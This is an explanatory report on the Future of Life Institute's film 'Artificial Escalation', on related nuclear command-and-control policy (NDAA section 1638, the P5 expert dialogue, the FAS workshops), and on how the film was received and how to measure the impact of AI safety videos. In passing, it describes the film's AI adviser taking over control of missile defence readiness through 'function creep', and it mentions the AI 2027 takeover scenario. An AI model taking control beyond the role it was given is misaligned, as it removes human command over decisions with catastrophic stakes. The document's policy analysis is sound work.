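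Encode, an AI policy campaign group, said in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it had led the coalition behind the provision and helped to develop key parts of it. It thanked Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, but did not mention FLI or the film. FLI could still have been involved, because Encode did not name the other organisations in the coalition. The two groups worked together soon afterwards, when both helped sponsor Physicians for Social Responsibility's *The Future at Stake*, a public webinar in April 2025 at which Hamza Chaudhry spoke for FLI.

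### Talks among the nuclear powers

FLI's best-documented contact with diplomats and military officials came through a project that began before the film. From January 2022 to December 2024, it supported an unofficial dialogue among experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran the dialogue and consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. Military officials took part in the last meeting.

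The FLI and Strategic Foresight Group's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) came out of these talks. It deals with much the same danger as the film but doesn't use the film to make its case. If only one of two countries speeds up its analysis, its leaders gain time to think, but if both do, neither gains an advantage and machines may end up making more of the decisions.

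Some of its proposals would have helped the film's characters a lot. The five countries would promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. In the film's backstory, such an attack starts the chain of alerts. The countries would also keep launch commands on a separate network from early warning and decision support, check any AI warning against another source, and set up a channel for reporting AI malfunctions.

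FLI and its partner admitted that the five countries would find it hard to agree. Algorithms are secret, and inspectors cannot count them as they can missiles. FLI and its partner thought it might be "utopian" to demand any transparency about algorithms, and suggested starting with systems that can at least explain their conclusions to their operators.

### The workshops in Washington

In 2025 FLI began to fund a series of meetings on AI and global risks with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945. The first, on 27 February, brought together 30 people, including some from Congress and the executive branch. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) sets out what they discussed.

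They noted that AI was already in parts of the nuclear command system, mainly early warning and signal processing. This was mostly older, rule-based software, which they considered fairly low-risk. They worried more about AI in planning, targeting and decision support, where there is little real data and people may have no time to check the output.

They also knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add more AI. Congress had adopted section 1638 only two months earlier, but officials could not use its general principle to judge whether a particular system was safe enough. There was still time to develop guidance and metrics, because much of the US nuclear command system was too old to run modern AI.

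One discussion addressed the film's premise that commanders adopt AI to get more time. Some participants thought AI could give commanders longer to decide. Others feared it could leave them less time, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions. FAS recommended comparing any AI proposal with simpler ways of gaining time, such as changes in doctrine, a useful comparison that the commanders in the film never seem to make.

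Some participants expected older national leaders to be wary of AI, while others thought leaders were often keener on it than the people below them.

The second nuclear workshop, on 10 February 2026, had more than 60 participants. Markey and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, spoke to the group. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the participants sorted possible uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to directing nuclear forces. They thought the risks varied too much for a general verdict for or against AI.

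They did share one of the film's main worries, which was speed. FAS called it the most consistent concern of the day, and one panellist argued that slowness can be useful in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. Participants also found that policymakers often don't understand what current models can do, and that AI developers don't understand how nuclear operations work. They wanted the government to test people and software together, since a model that does well alone may still mislead the officer using it.

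FAS then suggested rules against "function creep", in which a tool that the military buys for one purpose gradually takes on riskier ones. TLDR is a good example of what can happen without such rules, because the military buys it as an adviser but it ends up controlling the readiness of missile defences.

The workshops are better evidence of FLI's influence than of the film's. FLI funded and helped organise them, and FAS's main findings and recommendations do not mention *Artificial Escalation*. The participants wanted firm limits on AI in launch decisions but saw a place for it in maintenance, cybersecurity and treaty verification, whereas the op-ed called integration a terrible idea.

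FAS and FLI ended their 18-month project with a gala in Washington on 20 May 2026. The invited guests included Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), the bill would ban the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Almost three years after the film, legislators were still proposing to ban automated launch and had given much less attention to the software that advises commanders.

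## Who watched the film and how it was received

Nobody seems to have published a dated view count for *Artificial Escalation*. Neither FLI's video page nor the project page gives the number of views. There is better evidence of how FLI promoted the film, and there are a few scattered reactions from viewers.

### What FLI counted

FLI opened the July 2023 issue of its newsletter with the film and asked more than 29,000 subscribers to watch and share it. It did not report how many did. The next issue, *'Imagine A World' is out today!*, went to more than 40,000 subscribers and did not mention the film. The increase in subscribers is hard to attribute to the film, since FLI had also just moved to a new newsletter platform.

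In FLI's 2023 annual report, Tegmark and Aguirre listed the film among the year's "impactful projects" but gave no figure for its impact. Their figures are for FLI as a whole: over 33,000 signatures on the open letter, 40,000 newsletter readers, more than 10,000 podcast listeners, 1,300 articles mentioning FLI in six months, and more than 30 major speaking engagements. These figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and most of the attention probably had more to do with the letter than with the film.

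In September 2025, an EA Forum commenter said that FLI's YouTube channel had about 17 million views, including about 12 million for its three most popular videos, on slaughterbots and nuclear war, and about 1 million for its podcast. If *Artificial Escalation* is not one of those three videos, these figures give a very rough upper limit of 4 million for its views on the channel, because that total also includes the channel's other videos.

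It could be one of the three, in which case the ceiling doesn't apply. But the commenter may have meant FLI's simulation of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, released at the end of June 2023 and announced in *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet* (2023). The simulation and "Artificial Escalation" came out less than three weeks apart, so their audiences are easy to confuse.

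### The EA Forum and LessWrong

Neither the EA Forum nor LessWrong, a related site whose members write a lot about AI risk, appears to have a thread about the film.

This doesn't mean that people there disliked the film or agreed with it. Many may never have seen it. Others may have thought it was for newcomers to the subject and seen no reason to discuss it with readers who already worried about AI.

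One EA Forum post, Tao's summary of the automation-bias experiment, cites "FLI, 2023" in a list of experts who worry that AI could destabilise nuclear command even with people in the loop. The citation could refer to the film, but FLI's literature review from the same month seems more likely, because the other works in the list are written research. Tao did not discuss the film.

### Reactions elsewhere

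Someone posted the film on Scanalyst, a small discussion forum, with links to FLI's project page and the SIPRI report. The post got five likes and one reply. The person who replied found something like the film's story "entirely plausible", mainly because they thought people can no longer tell real information from fake.

That is one of the five dangers FLI listed when it announced the film, but Tegmark emphasized speed more when TIME interviewed him about it. The reply shows that a sympathetic viewer could come away with a different main lesson from the one Tegmark had in mind, though a single reply can't show what most viewers took from the film.

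The Digital Speaker, a futurist's website, called the film a "must-watch" in a post of a few sentences. The longest discussion, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, came from FLI's own staff, so it isn't an independent review. No film critic or nuclear specialist seems to have published a substantial review.

All of these reactions are favourable, but there are very few of them, and people who share a film have usually liked it.

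### A formula for AI safety videos

Two years after the film came out, writers on the EA Forum began to ask how much good AI safety videos do for their cost. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed a formula for estimating this in September 2025, and Michaël Trazzi, who makes such videos, responded a few days later in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025).

The formula starts with viewer-minutes, which are views multiplied by the video's length and by the share of it that the average viewer watches. It then adjusts for quality and divides by cost:

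*Value per dollar = viewer-minutes × audience × fidelity × message ÷ cost*

The audience rating is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important idea, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. If someone would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of a Miles video, its fidelity is 1/4. The message rating runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video's message matches what the rater wants people to hear.

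Abramovitch and Chen thought good channels achieved about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average global wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any adjustment.

A commenter tried the calculation on "Writing Doom", Suzy Shepherd's 2024 short film about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. FLI interviewed Shepherd about it on its podcast, and the film won a $20,000 grand prize in an FLI contest. It had 507,000 views and is 27 minutes long. If the average viewer watched a third of it, then:

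*507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes*

The film got about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar if the prize is counted as its cost. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 150 to 300 for good channels because it leaves out all three quality ratings.

The cost is also a guess. Trazzi thought Shepherd might have spent less than $10,000, which would more than double the result. But Abramovitch and Chen count a creator's unpaid time at its market rate, which could easily bring the result back down.

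For *Artificial Escalation*, most of the inputs are missing:

| Input | "Writing Doom" | *Artificial Escalation* |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 507,000 | No dated figure |
| Length | 27 minutes | FLI's pages do not give it |
| Share watched | Assumed to be one-third | Unknown |
| Audience | Not rated | Unknown, apart from newsletter readers and a reported screening in Congress |
| Fidelity and message | Not rated | Open to anyone who has seen the film, but subjective |
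| Cost | $20,000 prize as a stand-in | FLI does not appear to have published it |

To match "Writing Doom", the film would need about 2.3 million minutes of viewing for every $10,000 FLI spent. If the film were ten minutes long and the average viewer watched a third of it, that would take 684,000 views. Viewers tend to watch a larger share of short videos, which would lower the number. But FLI made the film with a professional production company and may well have spent several times $10,000.

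### The 80,000 Hours video

The best-known success among these videos is "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", released in 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It retells AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. The video had passed 10 million views by March 2026, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026) in *New Video*.

*Artificial Escalation* would have reached less than half as many people even if it had received all 4 million of the remaining views on FLI's channel.

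The 80,000 Hours video was also cheap for the attention it got. It cost about $160,000, including staff time, and by December 2025 people had watched it for 1.4 million hours (84 million minutes), or about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar. That is more than twice the estimate for "Writing Doom". The average viewer watched 29% of the video, which suggests that it is reasonable to assume people watch one-third of a long video.

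Both organisations used a story about the near future to explain a risk, but 80,000 Hours had several advantages. It promoted its video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers, about 17 times as many as FLI had in July 2023. It kept testing new titles and thumbnails after release. The AI 2027 scenario was already popular, and other channels' videos about it also did unusually well. FLI's subject was narrower, and fewer people were thinking about AI in 2023.

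Luck also affects how many people watch a video. The 80,000 Hours team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its video and was off by a factor of more than 100, so a modest audience for another film isn't strong evidence that its makers did a bad job.

The video had 10 million views, but Messinger and Floyd wrote that they felt their first two videos had been "circling around the central message", so they made a third that went through the whole argument.

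### Does watch time measure the right thing?

Trazzi argued that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video urging viewers to email their representatives about AI, which led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A video by the larger channel Rational Animations, made with the same campaign group, had 1.4 million views but seems to have led to far fewer emails.

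Trazzi instead proposes multiplying views by the share of viewers who take the action a video promotes, while keeping the three quality ratings. Trazzi had a stake in the argument, because Abramovitch and Chen had rated Trazzi's channels poorly. But the email figures are a good reason to doubt that watch time predicts action.

*Artificial Escalation* would be hard to score this way because FLI asked viewers to do little more than share it. Someone could count shares, but a share might lead only to another view. Trazzi also admitted that counting actions could be short-sighted, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

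The film might do better under another of Trazzi's proposals, to give extra credit for original work. Trazzi thought "Writing Doom" would change a viewer's mind more than yet another video about AI 2027. *Artificial Escalation* also tells a new story, on a subject few AI safety videos cover.

The formula may also be unfair to short films. Michael Dickens, a commenter whom Trazzi quotes, thought the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less, and that longer videos engage them more. Both could be right, since a film might make its point in several minutes without needing half an hour.

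None of these measures shows whether the film changed viewers' beliefs. A survey could measure this, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about risks to humanity, has run such surveys on its own media work. It reported that on average 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk, and that the change lasted.

The film has no before-and-after figure for its audience's views, but FLI's newsletter reported one for a public debate in June 2023, in which Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that AI posed an existential threat. The share of the audience who agreed fell from 67% to 64%. The three-point drop may mean very little, because the voting app had failed and the second poll took place by email over the following day.

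It would be almost impossible to find the effect of one short film in general opinion polls. In September 2023, FLI reported a poll in which 86% of American voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, but concern was already rising quickly for many other reasons.

### A film partly for policymakers

For a film about nuclear command, a few viewers could matter more than all the rest. After watching "WarGames", Reagan asked a question that led to a directive on computer security. Abramovitch and Chen's formula can account for such viewers through its audience rating, which they suggested might reach a billion if the US president were the only viewer.

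But the result then depends almost entirely on the rating. If 30 congressional aides watched all of a ten-minute film, that would be 300 viewer-minutes. To match the total for "Writing Doom", each aide would have to count as much as about 15,000 average viewers of that film. People might disagree about whether to accept that weight, depending on whether they think aides shape legislation or forget most of what they see, and the formula doesn't help to decide who is right.

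Knowing who came to a screening and what they did afterwards would be more useful. In *Seat at the Table*, an EA Forum post about a later film, Shepherd wrote that a film's effect is always hard to gauge, and asked people to show the later film to others who knew little about AI and report how they responded. Such reports had been very helpful with "Writing Doom". They are anecdotes, and people may pass on the encouraging ones more often, but they can show what viewers misunderstood.

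FLI could have done something similar at its screening in Congress by asking people before and after the film whether they would restrict only automated launch or also the software that advises commanders.
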